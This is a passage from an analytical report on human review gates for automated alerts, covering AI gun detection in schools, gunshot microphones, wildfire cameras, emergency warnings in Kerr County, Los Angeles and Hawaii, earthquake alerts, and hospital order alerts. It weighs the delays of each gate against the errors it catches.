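ZeroEyes' co-founder Sam Alaimo told The Washington Post that neither the company nor the school thought it had made an error, since sending police was better than not sending them. He said school and police officials want an alert if there is "a fraction of a doubt". The district's superintendent said the system had worked as intended. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union sees this tendency to send an alert when in doubt as a flaw. He argues that a reviewer who is told that the computer has found a gun and that seconds may be critical will lean towards calling it a weapon.

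Both men are probably right about how the reviewers behave, but they disagree about whether a gate that passes every doubtful case is worth having. Such a gate is still useful if most detections are obviously harmless, but its reviewers will do little to stop convincing mistakes, which are also the most likely to frighten the police. The public also did not learn who had made the decision. The reviewers work at a company monitoring centre, and the people who defended the alert afterwards were executives and school officials. This is weaker accountability than when a paramedic accepts advice under her own name.

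Slower review may catch more errors, although these two incidents are very weak evidence. Omnilert's staff forwarded the Kenwood image within seconds, and school officials who took up to two minutes rejected it. The complaint says the officials recognised a bag of crisps, which undercuts Omnilert's claim that the object still looks like a gun to most people. In Florida, the clarinet passed a first look, but a closer look at the same image raised doubts.

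The two cases differed in whether the correction reached the officers. In Florida it came after the lockdown had begun, but the dispatchers passed it straight to the officer who was searching. In effect this was parallel review. At Kenwood the correction came more than ten minutes before anyone called the local precinct, but the officers who went to the school had not seen it.

### What the alert counts can and can't show

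Both incidents became news because something went wrong. When a reviewer cancels an alert and it stays cancelled, it doesn't make the news, so the two incidents can't be used to estimate how often gates like these fail.

In Baltimore County, the inspector general found that Omnilert's reviewers filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). Fewer than 1% of the alerts the company forwarded to the school system between November 2023 and November 2025 required notifying the police. If both rates hold, the company forwards 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects, and fewer than four require notifying the police.

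If police had gone to every forwarded alert instead of relying on this gate, more than 99 in 100 visits would have been unnecessary. The students' lawyer says the county gets 12 false positives a day. Spread evenly over its 165 schools, that is about one per school every two weeks. A principal would therefore see harmless objects flagged much less often than the central reviewers would, and might find them more alarming.

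Some of the alerts in the 99% involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so, as Matthews points out, the figure isn't quite the false positive rate the lawsuit takes it to be. The counts don't include real guns that reviewers dismissed, or guns the software never flagged. In January 2025, a student killed a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville while Omnilert's system was running. The system raised no alarm because the gun wasn't visible to its cameras, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026).

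There are no comparable figures for ZeroEyes. A company spokesperson told The Washington Post that its product had detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years, but the company has released little public data on accuracy or false positives, according to Jacobs in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*. Undark found little to no empirical evidence that such systems have prevented shootings in real settings like schools.

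The formula for when a gate is worthwhile helps explain the disagreement between Alaimo and his critics. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 99 of every 100 forwarded alerts are false (q = 0.99) and that an unnecessary armed response does 10 units of harm (W = 10). Suppose also that the reviewer stops 95% of the false alerts and wrongly cancels 1% of the alerts about real guns. Whether the gate is worthwhile then depends on how much good a prompt response to a real gun does.

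| Benefit of a prompt response to a real gun (G) | Benefit lost per minute (h) | Gate delay (d) | Harm prevented | Cost of the gate | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 2 minutes | 9.4 | 1.1 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 500 | 2 minutes | 9.4 | 10.9 | No |
| 10,000 | 500 | 30 seconds | 9.4 | 3.5 | Yes |

Someone who would accept a hundred unnecessary armed responses to get one prompt response should want the gate even with a two-minute delay, but someone who would accept a thousand should want it only if the check is faster. Neither ratio is absurd, and schools that buy these systems would benefit from discussing which is closer to their own view.

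When it announced the product's third generation, Omnilert said its staff can verify an alert in as little as three seconds. Even that might not have helped at Antioch, where the gunman fired ten shots in 17 seconds. A school could set a different gate for each action, for example by locking the doors as soon as the software raises an alarm but sending armed police only after a person confirms it. Lockdowns are less dangerous than drawn guns, but a county with 12 false alerts a day couldn't lock a school for every one, so the company's first filter would still have to come before the doors lock.

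### Gunshot microphones

SoundThinking's ShotSpotter system uses microphones spread around a city to detect gunfire. An algorithm classifies each loud bang. An employee then listens to every potential gunshot and confirms the classification or changes it, for instance to fireworks, according to the Pulitzer Center, which supported an Associated Press investigation of the system. SoundThinking aims to alert police within 60 seconds of the shots, so the reviewer has well under a minute.

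Reviewers work from a confidential 19-page manual, according to the Associated Press article *Confidential document reveals key human role in gunshot tech*. They should listen for the rhythm of gunfire, check whether the recording's visual pattern looks like "a sideways Christmas tree", and ask themselves whether they are completely certain they are hearing a gun. These criteria leave a lot to judgment. According to the article, the gunshot-detection company said in 2021 that reviewers reverse the algorithm's decision 10% of the time.

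That figure shows that the reviewers don't accept everything, but not whether their changes are improvements. A reviewer who corrected the algorithm's mistakes and one who reversed it at random could both produce 10%. The company told the Associated Press that the human role is a positive check on the algorithm and that the manual reflects the high standards of accuracy reviewers must meet. Max (2023), in *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method*, argues that the whole method, including the examiners, is untested. Without much difficulty, the company could mix recordings of known gunshots and known fireworks into the reviewers' normal queue, without telling them which is which, and count the mistakes.

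City auditors have examined what officers find when they respond to gunshot alerts. In June 2024, an audit found that 13% of New York's alerts identified confirmed shootings, CBS News reported. The highest monthly share was 20%, according to Smart Cities Dive. Officers responded to 940 alerts in June 2023, so at 13%, about 122 would have been confirmed shootings. Chicago's inspector general reported in 2021 that police had found evidence of a gun crime after about 9% of alerts.

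The audit doesn't support the claim by Brad Lander, then New York's comptroller, that the system had got it "wrong 87 percent of the time". If someone fires into the air and drives off, officers may find no victim, witness or cartridge case, and the alert counts as unconfirmed even though the reviewer was right. ShotSpotter replied that the audit had focused on the wrong metrics, which is a fair objection when judging reviewers. The actual false alarm rate could be well below 87%. But the company is asking cities to pay for alerts whose accuracy they mostly can't check, and a better metric would require a test like the one above.

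The police also cannot learn much from the sounds that reviewers dismiss, because no officer goes to look. If a reviewer mistakes a gunshot for a firework, the police find out only if someone else reports it. In Seattle, by contrast, patients disappear from the department's records when a dispatcher accepts advice to transfer them.

The contract may also have affected how cautious the reviewers were. Its performance targets focused on avoiding missed incidents, and the company met them most of the time, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*. The targets didn't measure whether alerts led to confirmed shootings. The Comptroller's office later said in *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* that this gave the company a significant incentive to report too much, with no penalty for false positives.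 If only missed gunshots count against a company, its managers have good reason to tell reviewers to pass anything doubtful. A city could weaken that incentive by also setting a target for false alarms, though it would first need a way to measure them.

The case for ShotSpotter is largely about speed, and the findings on speed are mixed. Eric Piza and colleagues found that the sensors in Kansas City, Missouri, reported gunfire sooner than 911 callers did. But officers who go to an alert are unavailable for other calls. The economists Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares studied the system's spread across Chicago's police districts. They found that after a district got the system, police dispatched officers to the most urgent 911 calls about a minute later, and those officers arrived nearly two minutes later. A lenient gate can therefore slow the response to people who had nothing to do with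 the alarm. This delay is one of the harms the formula leaves out, and in Chicago it may have been among the largest.

### Wildfire cameras

California's state fire agency, Cal Fire, uses AI to scan images from ALERTCalifornia, a network of more than 1,000 cameras run by the University of California San Diego. When the software flags possible smoke, staff at one of the agency's command centres check the image before they send crews.

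Reviewers of wildfire camera alarms can turn the camera, zoom in, check the same ridge from another camera, or wait a minute to see whether the smoke is growing or was only dust or fog. Reviewers at ZeroEyes or ShotSpotter mostly judge the same image or recording that set off the alarm, so they are likely to repeat the software's mistakes. New evidence should help reviewers catch more mistakes than a second look at the same evidence, though nobody seems to have measured this for wildfire cameras.

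Cal Fire began testing the software in the summer of 2023 and said that in the first two months the software identified 77 fires before anyone called 911. In one case the agency described, a camera picked up a fire at about 3 a.m. in the Cleveland National Forest, east of San Diego. The AI alerted a fire captain, who called in about 60 firefighters, and they put the fire out within 45 minutes.

The count of 77 covers only successes. Judging the gate also requires knowing how many alarms staff dismissed, how many of those were real fires, and how many minutes the software gained on each of the 77. The agency publicised the night fire because it went well, so that case has the opposite selection problem from the school incidents.

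Confirmation matters less for wildfire alarms than for gun alarms in a school, because a fire engine sent to what turns out to be fog frightens nobody and can turn around. On an ordinary day, Cal Fire could reasonably send one engine towards any flagged smoke in a remote area while staff check the image, and hold back bulldozers and aircraft until they confirm it. On the worst days of the fire season, confirmation matters more because an unnecessary trip could leave a real fire without an engine. Staff also have the most alarms to check on those days, so an agency that relies on confirmation would need to bring in more reviewers in advance.

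## Public warnings that waited for approval, and one that did not wait enough

Once staff have confirmed a wildfire camera alarm, crews can set off, but people living near the fire may also need to leave, and an official usually has to approve the warning. The best-documented failures of these approvals mostly don't involve AI, but they show the harm an approval step can do in a real disaster. In Kerr County, Texas, a supervisor approved a flood alert within a minute, but the alert went out at least 17 minutes later. In Los Angeles County, hours passed between a suggestion from firefighters and an evacuation order. In Hawaii, a single employee was able to send the whole state a false missile warning, and nobody was ready to correct it. Earthquake alerts on the US West Coast go out without any approval, which avoids approval delays.

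### Kerr County: a one-minute approval inside a much longer delay

Before dawn on 4 July 2025, the Guadalupe River flooded Kerr County. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service’s Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) reports that 117 people died there, including 37 children, and that two people were still missing that September.

Residents could get two kinds of phone alert. The National Weather Service (NWS) can send a warning to nearly every phone in a chosen area. The county could also use CodeRED, a service that mainly reaches people who have signed up.

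At 4:22 a.m., with water covering the highway in the riverside community of Hunt, a firefighter radioed to ask for a CodeRED alert telling residents to find higher ground. "We have to get that approved with our supervisor," a dispatcher replied, according to the audio in KSAT's *Flood timeline* (2025). Most of the other times below come from Sheriff Larry Leitha's testimony to state legislators, as reported in KXXV's *Kerr County sheriff details timeline for early hours of July 4 floods*.

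| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1:14 a.m. | The NWS sends a flash flood warning to phones |
| 2:53 a.m. | A riverside inn reports rising water to 911 |
| 3:30 a.m. | A family on a roof asks for rescue by air, and Leitha later calls this the "all hands on deck" moment |
| 3:57 a.m. | Callers at Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp, ask for evacuation |
| 4:03 a.m. | The NWS upgrades its warning to a flash flood emergency, its most urgent level |
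| 4:22 a.m. | The firefighter requests a CodeRED alert |
| 4:23 a.m. | A sergeant approves it |
| 4:40 or 5:01 a.m. | The alert goes out (accounts differ) |
| 5:10 a.m. | The river at Hunt peaks at 37.52 feet |

The Texas Tribune's *As the floods hit, Kerrville officials’ messages show lack of information* (2025) reports that Leitha gave 5:01 as the time of the alert and that Kerrville's police chief received it at 5:02. But Texas Public Radio's *Texts among officials show confusion about missing campers during July 4 floods* (2026) gives the time as 4:40 and cites records showing that the alert reached 1,113 users. The county may have sent more than one message, or some phones may have received it late. The state legislature's investigation is unlikely to settle the question, because its final report concentrates on Camp Mystic. Texas Public Radio's *Report heading to Texas leaders cites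 Camp Mystic emergency planning failures* (2026) quotes committee member Joe Moody objecting that the committee had not yet looked at trailer parks or rural homes.

Later evidence indicates that officials took between 18 and 39 minutes to act on the firefighter's request, including one minute for the approval. Soon after the flood, Good Morning America had reported that they took nearly six hours.

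Most of that wait came after the approval, apparently because nobody was free to send the alert. Texas Public Radio's *Kerr County officials confirm 40-min lag in response on July 4* (2025) reports that Leitha told legislators the dispatchers were overwhelmed. The two of them handled 19 calls and 168 radio transmissions between 4:22 and 5:01, more than four a minute. Earlier, one had worked the radio while spending 24 minutes on the phone with a caller who had two young children and water coming into the house.

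This would look like a success in a log that recorded only gate delay. Emergency services should also measure the time from approval until the public receives the message.

The approval probably added little protection. The firefighter had reported water over the road, and a sergeant elsewhere was unlikely to know more. Letting dispatchers send flood alerts based on a first responder's report would have saved only a minute, but it would have spared them a conversation they had no time for.

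The longest delay came before anyone asked for a CodeRED alert, which happened 52 minutes after the family called from the roof. The Texas Tribune (2025) reports that the county's top official, its emergency management coordinator and the sheriff had all been asleep. The coordinator, William Thomas, was at home sick and woke at about 5:30. The county had a disaster plan that set out who would be in charge and how to warn the public, but officials appear not to have followed all of it.

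Thomas later told legislators that he had not sent his own alert through the federal system because the NWS had already triggered more than a dozen, all with a similar forecast. That might be a reason not to add another, but it can't explain why he sent none during the hours when he was asleep.

His explanation does point to a problem with the forecasts and the phone warnings. The NWS office had decided to label all its flash flood warnings as severe enough to reach phones. That is reasonable in an area so prone to flash floods, but it makes the warning for a deadly flood look like the others. The 1:14 warning was the ninth for that stretch of river since 2020, and the first eight had expired without mass casualties, according to The Kerr County Lead's *The monster in the canyon*. The forecast was for one to three inches of rain, with up to seven in places, but a gauge near the camps recorded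 twelve. There was no rain gauge further upstream, where the heaviest rain fell, and no river gauge on the South Fork, which runs past Camp Mystic.

The warning still came an estimated 106 minutes before the river reached flood stage at Hunt. In Kerrville, further downstream, the lead time was only 26 minutes against a goal of 65, according to Scripps News' *NWS gave uneven warnings, faced communication gaps in deadly Texas flood*. Poor data doesn't fully excuse the county either, because at 3:02 the forecasters told officials through their chat system that a "very dangerous flash flood event" was unfolding. A coordinator who was awake and reading the chat would have had good reason to act then, 80 minutes before the firefighter asked.

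Coverage was also poor. The area has limited mobile reception, and the CodeRED alert reached 1,113 people, about 2% of the county's population, although it was meant for only part of the county. The Kerr County Lead reported, citing later testimony, that the NWS's phone alert covered only the western part of the county. Officials who lived in Kerrville therefore would not have received it.

The first death had occurred by 3:30, and several people had probably died at Camp Mystic by 4:00, so an instant approval at 4:22 would have come too late for them. But the river at Hunt kept rising until 5:10, and a prompt message might have helped people who still had time to reach higher ground.

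### The Eaton Fire: hours without a clear decision

The Eaton Fire broke out above Altadena, in Los Angeles County, on the evening of 7 January 2025. It and the Palisades Fire killed more than 30 people. The county hired the consulting firm McChrystal Group to review its alerts and evacuations. The firm's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025) covers the decisions and public messages of the county's main emergency agencies.

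Firefighters in the field could suggest an evacuation, but officials with the authority to order it had to decide, and staff then had to define the area and send the message through alerting software. Just before midnight, firefighters suggested evacuating the area from Altadena to La Cañada Flintridge, according to PBS SoCal. The order for Altadena west of Lake Avenue did not go out until around 3:30 a.m. Nearly everyone the fire killed was in that part of Altadena.

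International Fire and Safety Journal's *Five lessons from the Los Angeles wildfire report on emergency alerts* reports that issuing an order took 20 to 30 minutes and that staff had limited training on the new software. Sending was slow, but it accounts for only about half an hour of the three-and-a-half-hour delay.

Los Angeles County's own summary of the findings (2025) describes the county's evacuation policies as "outdated, unclear and contradictory" and reports that they did not clearly say who was responsible for issuing warnings and orders. LAist's *LA County report on Eaton and Palisades fires finds failings* also describes poor documentation and confusion about who had authority over evacuation decisions.

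In Kerr County, the dispatcher knew she needed a supervisor's approval, and a supervisor gave it within a minute. In Los Angeles County, the person whose approval was needed may not have known that a decision was pending. The poor documentation also makes it hard to tell whether a suggestion was rejected or lost, which a log with a named reviewer and a deadline would have shown.

The delay also had other causes. The county's emergency management office was badly short of staff, and Associated Press' *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (2025) attributes the delay to both a lack of resources and outdated alert policies. High winds grounded aircraft, including surveillance flights, almost as soon as the fire started, so commanders had trouble seeing where it was going. But when commanders can't see a fire from the air, reports from crews on the ground are more valuable,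 and the case for acting on them quickly is stronger. An unnecessary evacuation can clog roads and endanger frail people, but it is usually much less dangerous than sleeping through a fire.

The evidence that the county has fixed the problem is weak. When the review came out in September 2025, the sheriff and the fire chief said they were by then better prepared for such fires. The county's supervisors accepted the review on 30 September. That December, the county's acting chief executive, Nicchitta (2025), told them in *Implementing After Action Report Recommendations* that the gaps the review identified "jeopardize the County's ability" to respond in extreme emergencies. In May 2026, Sutton, Treloar and colleagues (2026) described in *Forged in Fire* how the review had helped the county transform its approach, but they work for the firm that wrote the review.

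A timed drill would be more convincing. The county could run one unannounced late at night, with a crew suggesting an evacuation, and measure how long a test message takes to reach phones. Nuclear plants already time their emergency actions in a similar way.

### Hawaii: one sender and no way back

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent a false missile alert to phones and broadcasters across the state. The message read: "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL." All Hawaii News' *Full report* (2018) reproduces the preliminary findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) investigation.

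It was a drill, which the agency ran at a change of shift. The outgoing and incoming supervisors misunderstood each other, so nobody supervised it properly. The employee who sent the alert missed or misunderstood the instructions saying it was an exercise and believed the threat was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. The recorded announcement had included the words "This is not a drill", which the employee remembered accurately. The FCC could not fully assess this account in its preliminary findings because it had been unable to interview the employee (MPR News, 2018).

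The software asked the employee to confirm the alert before sending it. Confirmation by the same person is a very weak gate because it can catch a wrong click but not a sincere, mistaken belief that a missile is on its way.

The agency had no rule requiring a second person to approve an alert. An FCC official told the Senate Commerce Committee that a second warning officer's approval would have prevented the false alert, because the employee was the only one who thought the threat was real. That argument is strong in this case, but it assumes the second officer understood that it was a drill. If both officers had misheard the recording, they would probably both have approved the alert. Two people reviewing the same mistaken AI recommendation could likewise both be misled by it.

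The agency realised its mistake very quickly but took 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert system. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* puts the first official announcement on social media at 8:20, 13 minutes after the alert. People who had received the warning on their phones would not necessarily have seen that announcement.

Several things held up the correction. The checklist for the exercise had no procedure for correcting a false alert, and the agency wasn't ready to immediately send a correction through the systems it had used for the warning. It also lacked reliable backup channels for contacting other officials, according to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*. Meanwhile, many 911 calls could not get through. Staff consulted the federal agency that runs the alert platform before sending the correction, although they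 did not need its permission.

Hawaii then began requiring two credentialed warning officers to sign in and validate every alert and test. Supervisors must get advance notice of drills, and the agency has written a template for correcting false alerts. The FCC concluded that reasonable safeguards of this kind would have prevented both the false alert and the slow correction, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*.

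The two-person rule makes a false alert harder to send, but it also makes a real one more likely to fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two officers are on duty and each has an independent 5% chance of being unable to respond. If either can send the warning alone, it fails only when both are unavailable, or 0.25% of the time, but if both must sign, it fails when either is unavailable, or 9.75% of the time. With three officers on duty and any two able to sign, it fails about 0.7% of the time. A missile office staffed around the clock might be able to keep three officers on duty, but Kerr County had two dispatchers handling everything.

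Two people should probably check a correction as well as the original warning, because a mistaken all-clear during a real attack could send people out of their shelters. Delay caused a lot of fear in Hawaii, so the correction should be written in advance, which will make the check much faster.

### ShakeAlert: warnings that nobody approves

ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) operates on the West Coast, detects earthquakes that have already begun and warns people before strong shaking reaches them. It works because electronic messages travel much faster than seismic waves. The waves that do most of the shaking move through rock at roughly 3.5 kilometres a second, so a simple estimate of the warning time is:

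warning time = distance ÷ 3.5 − time to detect and deliver − time to review

The table assumes that detection and delivery take 10 seconds and adds a hypothetical reviewer who needs 15.

| Distance from where the earthquake starts | Strong shaking arrives after | Automatic warning | Warning after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km | 9 seconds | None | None |
| 50 km | 14 seconds | 4 seconds | None |
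| 100 km | 29 seconds | 19 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 200 km | 57 seconds | 47 seconds | 32 seconds |

With these numbers, people within 35 kilometres get no warning from the automatic system. Adding a reviewer extends that distance to about 88 kilometres, which makes the area without a warning more than six times larger. People in this area are also likely to feel the strongest shaking. Acting on a false alarm usually means getting under a table for a minute, so a reviewer would prevent little harm. Automatic reactor shutdown rests on similar reasoning.

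People make the important decisions beforehand, when they set the alert thresholds. ShakeAlert sends government phone alerts when the estimated magnitude is at least 5.0, to places where at least light shaking is expected. Apps such as MyShake use lower thresholds, starting at magnitude 4.5. Officials can change the thresholds after a bad result. In July 2019, a Los Angeles app sent no alert for two large earthquakes near Ridgecrest because the expected shaking in the city was too weak. Many users who felt the shaking thought the app had failed, and the city then lowered the threshold.

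Tests after real earthquakes provide some of the scrutiny that a reviewer would otherwise give. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* (2026) examines the magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Cape Mendocino, California, in December 2024, which was a hard test because it began offshore with few sensors nearby. The analysis covers both the algorithms that estimate an earthquake's size and location and the network that carries the sensor data, so engineers can look for the part that needs improvement.

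On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. The alert reached people through government messages, the MyShake app and phone operating systems. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) attributes the false alert to a combination of issues, including data from five seismometers. Requiring several sensors to agree is a bit like requiring two officers to sign, and either check can fail if the same fault affects all the sensors or both officers.

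USGS staff are on watch around the clock, but they audited the data only after the alert had gone out, then quickly corrected the error. They found that the alert was false and removed the earthquake from the agency's web pages, as seismologist Jeff McGuire explained in FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website*.

No named person approved the Carson City alert, but USGS still had to answer for the system that sent it. Six days later, members of Congress wrote to the agency's director that the false alert had reached residents hundreds of miles away, and asked about the criteria for sending alerts (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2025). Holding the agency accountable for its system suits a decision that officials make once and apply many times, but it works only if the agency publishes its thresholds and explains its failures.

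ShakeAlert's overall record is hard to establish. According to a Dailymotion video page, the system has issued more than 170 accurate alerts since 2019, with few false ones, but this is a weak source and it doesn't define "accurate". If the total is right, even five false alerts would be fewer than 3% of all alerts. There doesn't seem to be an official count of missed alerts, and any count would depend on the alert threshold. Los Angeles residents who felt the Ridgecrest earthquakes thought they had missed an alert, but the shaking there was below the threshold for sending one.

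### Delegation, ready-made messages and a default

Delegating authority in advance lets somebody on duty act without first finding a senior official. The Kerr County flood is modest evidence for doing this. The sheriff was asleep when the flood began, but a sergeant had the authority to approve the CodeRED alert and did so in one minute. The NWS office could also send its own warnings without approval from FEMA, the federal agency that runs the alert platform.

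Delegation helps only if the person with the authority is paying attention. In neighbouring Kendall County, the emergency coordinator was uneasy about the forecast and was still up at midnight on 3 July, in touch with the sheriff's office. He opened the county's emergency operations centre at 4 a.m., when his counterpart in Kerr County was asleep. The two counties faced different floods, so comparing them gives little indication of how many lives this saved.

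Hawaii's false missile alert shows the danger of delegating too much. A sensible rule would require more approval for messages that could do more harm if false. One dispatcher could tell a riverside community to move to higher ground, while a missile alert would need any two trained officers on duty. For an evacuation like Altadena's, the county could authorise the fire commander at the scene to order people out of the zones nearest the fire and leave decisions about the wider evacuation to headquarters.

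Hawaii also offers the most direct comparison between messages written in advance and messages written on the spot. The missile warning already existed as a template, so one employee could send it in moments. The correction had no template and took 38 minutes. Other obstacles contributed to the delay, but writing a correction in advance takes little effort.

In Kerr County, a template alone might not have helped much. The message told people in the Hunt area to "EVACUATE THE AREA OR GET TO HIGH GROUND", which takes perhaps a minute to type, but the two dispatchers were already answering calls and had trouble finding that minute. A system that sent a prepared message as soon as the sergeant approved it would have been more useful, because the job would not have gone back to them.

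The last remedy is a default action for when the approver doesn't answer. The NWS did something close to this in Kerr County. From 3:38 a.m., its forecasters tried repeatedly to reach the coordinator and the sheriff's office for reports from the ground. They couldn't reach either, and at 4:03 they upgraded the warning to a flash flood emergency without those reports. They were using their own authority, not a formal default, but waiting for a reply would have delayed the upgrade further.

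The legislature's investigator told the committee that a senior counsellor at Camp Mystic asked over a walkie-talkie what to do, and nobody answered. The investigation also found that several staff members had received no instructions for an emergency. A simple rule, such as moving the children uphill if water approaches the cabins and nobody answers within two minutes, would have given the counsellor permission to act. Nobody can know how many people it would have saved in the dark and fast-moving water.

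Kerr County has since put up six flood sirens, but in late June 2026 it had not settled how to activate them. Shorey Harmon, who now runs emergency management and is the only employee listed on the office's website, said he would decide using NWS reports and gauge readings, but he called the exact protocols a "work in progress", according to Texas Public Radio's *Kerr County has new flood sirens* (2026). If the decision rests with him alone, the county could again have a night when the only person who can raise the alarm is ill.

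A veto window would fit the sirens well. When the river passed a set level at a gauge, Harmon's phone would ring, and the sirens would sound after five minutes unless he or a deputy stopped them. Some legislators have shown interest in automatic alerts triggered by a rising river. The main obstacle is measurement, because the county has nine gauges on the Guadalupe but only one on each of its two upper forks, which together run for more than 40 miles. A broken gauge could wake people for nothing, and after several false alarms they might stay in bed, so the county would need to set the level carefully and check it after every flood.

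The river flooded again in July 2026. *Texas Hill Country floods test new warning systems* (Keller and Boone, 2026) describes this as a test of the changes made since the disaster. *How new flood sirens and warning upgrades helped Kerr County* (Salinas, 2026) reports that the county and the local river authority credited the new sirens and other upgrades with keeping the public informed. Both bodies have an interest in that conclusion, though it may well be true. A flood during which Harmon can be reached doesn't test how the system works without him. The county could test that by running a night drill with his phone switched off.

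## Hospital alerts that require a clinician's response

Hospitals offer the best measurements of what happens when software requires someone to respond. Their software can prompt clinicians to make similar decisions thousands of times a year, while a county may wait years for a flood that tests its sirens. The software also logs when each alert appeared and how the clinician responded, and patients usually stay long enough for researchers to learn what happened to them. Some hospitals have run randomised trials of their alerts. However, many of the alerts don't involve AI, and few work exactly like an approval gate.

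### Who has to wait

Alerts differ in how hard they are to bypass. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, an interview study, distinguishes four kinds. A prescriber can ignore a passive alert. She can close a soft stop without making a decision, but she must respond to a hard stop before continuing. The fourth kind is a prefilled default, such as a three-day supply of opioids.

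*Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* uses "hard stop" more strictly, for an alert that either blocks a dangerous order or lets it through only after a significant step, such as a call to a pharmacist. Ticking a box takes a second, but reaching a pharmacist at night could take much longer, so a finding about "hard stops" is hard to interpret without knowing which kind the hospital used.

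Either way, a hard stop blocks the clinician, whereas a gate on AI advice blocks the machine. The difference matters most when nobody responds.

| Arrangement | Who proposes the action | What has to wait | What happens if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissible alert about an order | Clinician | Nothing, or one click | The clinician can carry on with the order |
| Hard stop | Clinician | The clinician's order | The patient doesn't get the treatment |
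| Consent gate on AI advice | Software | The software's advice | Care continues as if there had been no advice |
| Parallel review | Software | Only the steps that are hard to undo | The team goes on preparing |

Trials of hard stops can measure how much a forced pause changes behaviour and how much delay it causes, but not how often clinicians catch wrong AI advice, because the software in these trials is checking the clinicians. A mistaken hard stop is probably also more dangerous than mistaken AI advice that needs approval, since it delays treatment a clinician has already chosen. That difference would shrink if staff came to rely on the AI to tell them when to treat.

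### The hard stop that delayed treatment

Warfarin prevents blood clots. The antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole strengthens its effect, so patients who take both can bleed dangerously. In 2006, Brian Strom and colleagues began a randomised trial of an alert against this combination at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia. The alert used a fixed rule, not AI, and "essentially prevented" clinicians from prescribing the two drugs together, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), a summary from the US patient-safety agency.

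The researchers assigned 1,981 clinicians to this near-hard stop or to the hospitals' standard practice. About 8,826 prescriptions for the two drugs set off 342 alerts, according to Penn Medicine, the health system where Strom worked. The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts in the near-hard-stop group (57.2%) and 20 of 148 in the control group (13.5%).

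The stop was therefore about four times as effective as standard practice, although clinicians still reordered the drug after 83 of the hard-stop alerts. But the stop also delayed the antibiotic for two patients and warfarin for two others, all of whom needed treatment immediately. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The university's review board ended the trial after six months.

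Accounts differ on whether the delays caused injury. Penn Medicine reported that none of the four patients was harmed, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the stop "actually hurt people". He may have been counting the delay itself as harm.

If clinicians in the hard-stop group had responded like the control group, they would have given the desired response to about 26 alerts instead of 111. By this rough calculation, the hard stop changed about 85 decisions and delayed four treatments, or one delay for every 21 changed decisions. With only four delays, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 180 alerts to one in 19.

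Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how many of the 85 patients would otherwise have bled, which the trial didn't measure. Most people who take both drugs presumably don't bleed badly, so the stop may have prevented only a few injuries. In the formula for when a gate is worthwhile, the stop's weaknesses were b, the chance of refusing a right decision, and d, the delay, which lasted days. The rule had no way to identify the unusual patient who needed both drugs at once.

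A three-day delay also suggests that nobody noticed the patient was still waiting. A hospital could reduce this risk by sending every blocked order to a named pharmacist with a deadline. If the deadline passed, a senior doctor would get a call, because neither giving nor withholding the drugs is safe by default.

A milder alert avoids such delays but may have little effect. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) compared a commercial passive alert with one that prescribers had to answer. Both warned against the dangerous combination of warfarin and anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen. Clinicians who had to answer the alert did not abandon the combination more often. A mandatory click on AI advice could be equally ineffective.

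Wider reviews are more favourable. In a 2018 review, Powers and colleagues found that most studies of hard stops reported improved care, though some also reported delays and workarounds. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review of 69 studies, covers prescribing alerts more broadly. Almost all the studies reported better prescribing, and most of those that measured patient outcomes reported a benefit. Hospitals may be less likely to publish failures, so these results probably look somewhat better than everyday practice.

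The 2025 review also mentions an alert meant to shorten preventive antibiotic courses in heart surgery. Surgical infections rose after it was introduced. As in Strom's trial, the alert was dangerous because its target, though right for most patients, was wrong for some.

The same review reports that clinicians "override" between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. These overrides probably include both alerts that doctors rejected after checking the patient and alerts they dismissed unread. A log that records only the click doesn't show which happened, so a high override rate could reflect bad alerts, careless doctors or both.

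### Sepsis alerts and the value of a quick answer

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and delayed treatment can be fatal. Johns Hopkins developed an AI system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), that monitors patient records and alerts clinicians to possible sepsis. A clinician then records on the system's page whether she thinks the patient has sepsis.

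*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, a 2022 paper by the TREWS team, summarises two years of data from five hospitals. TREWS screened 469,419 patient encounters and produced 31,591 alerts.

| Time since the alert | Alerts with a recorded evaluation |
|---|---|
| Within 1 hour | 53% |
| Within 3 hours | 73% |
| At any time | 89% |

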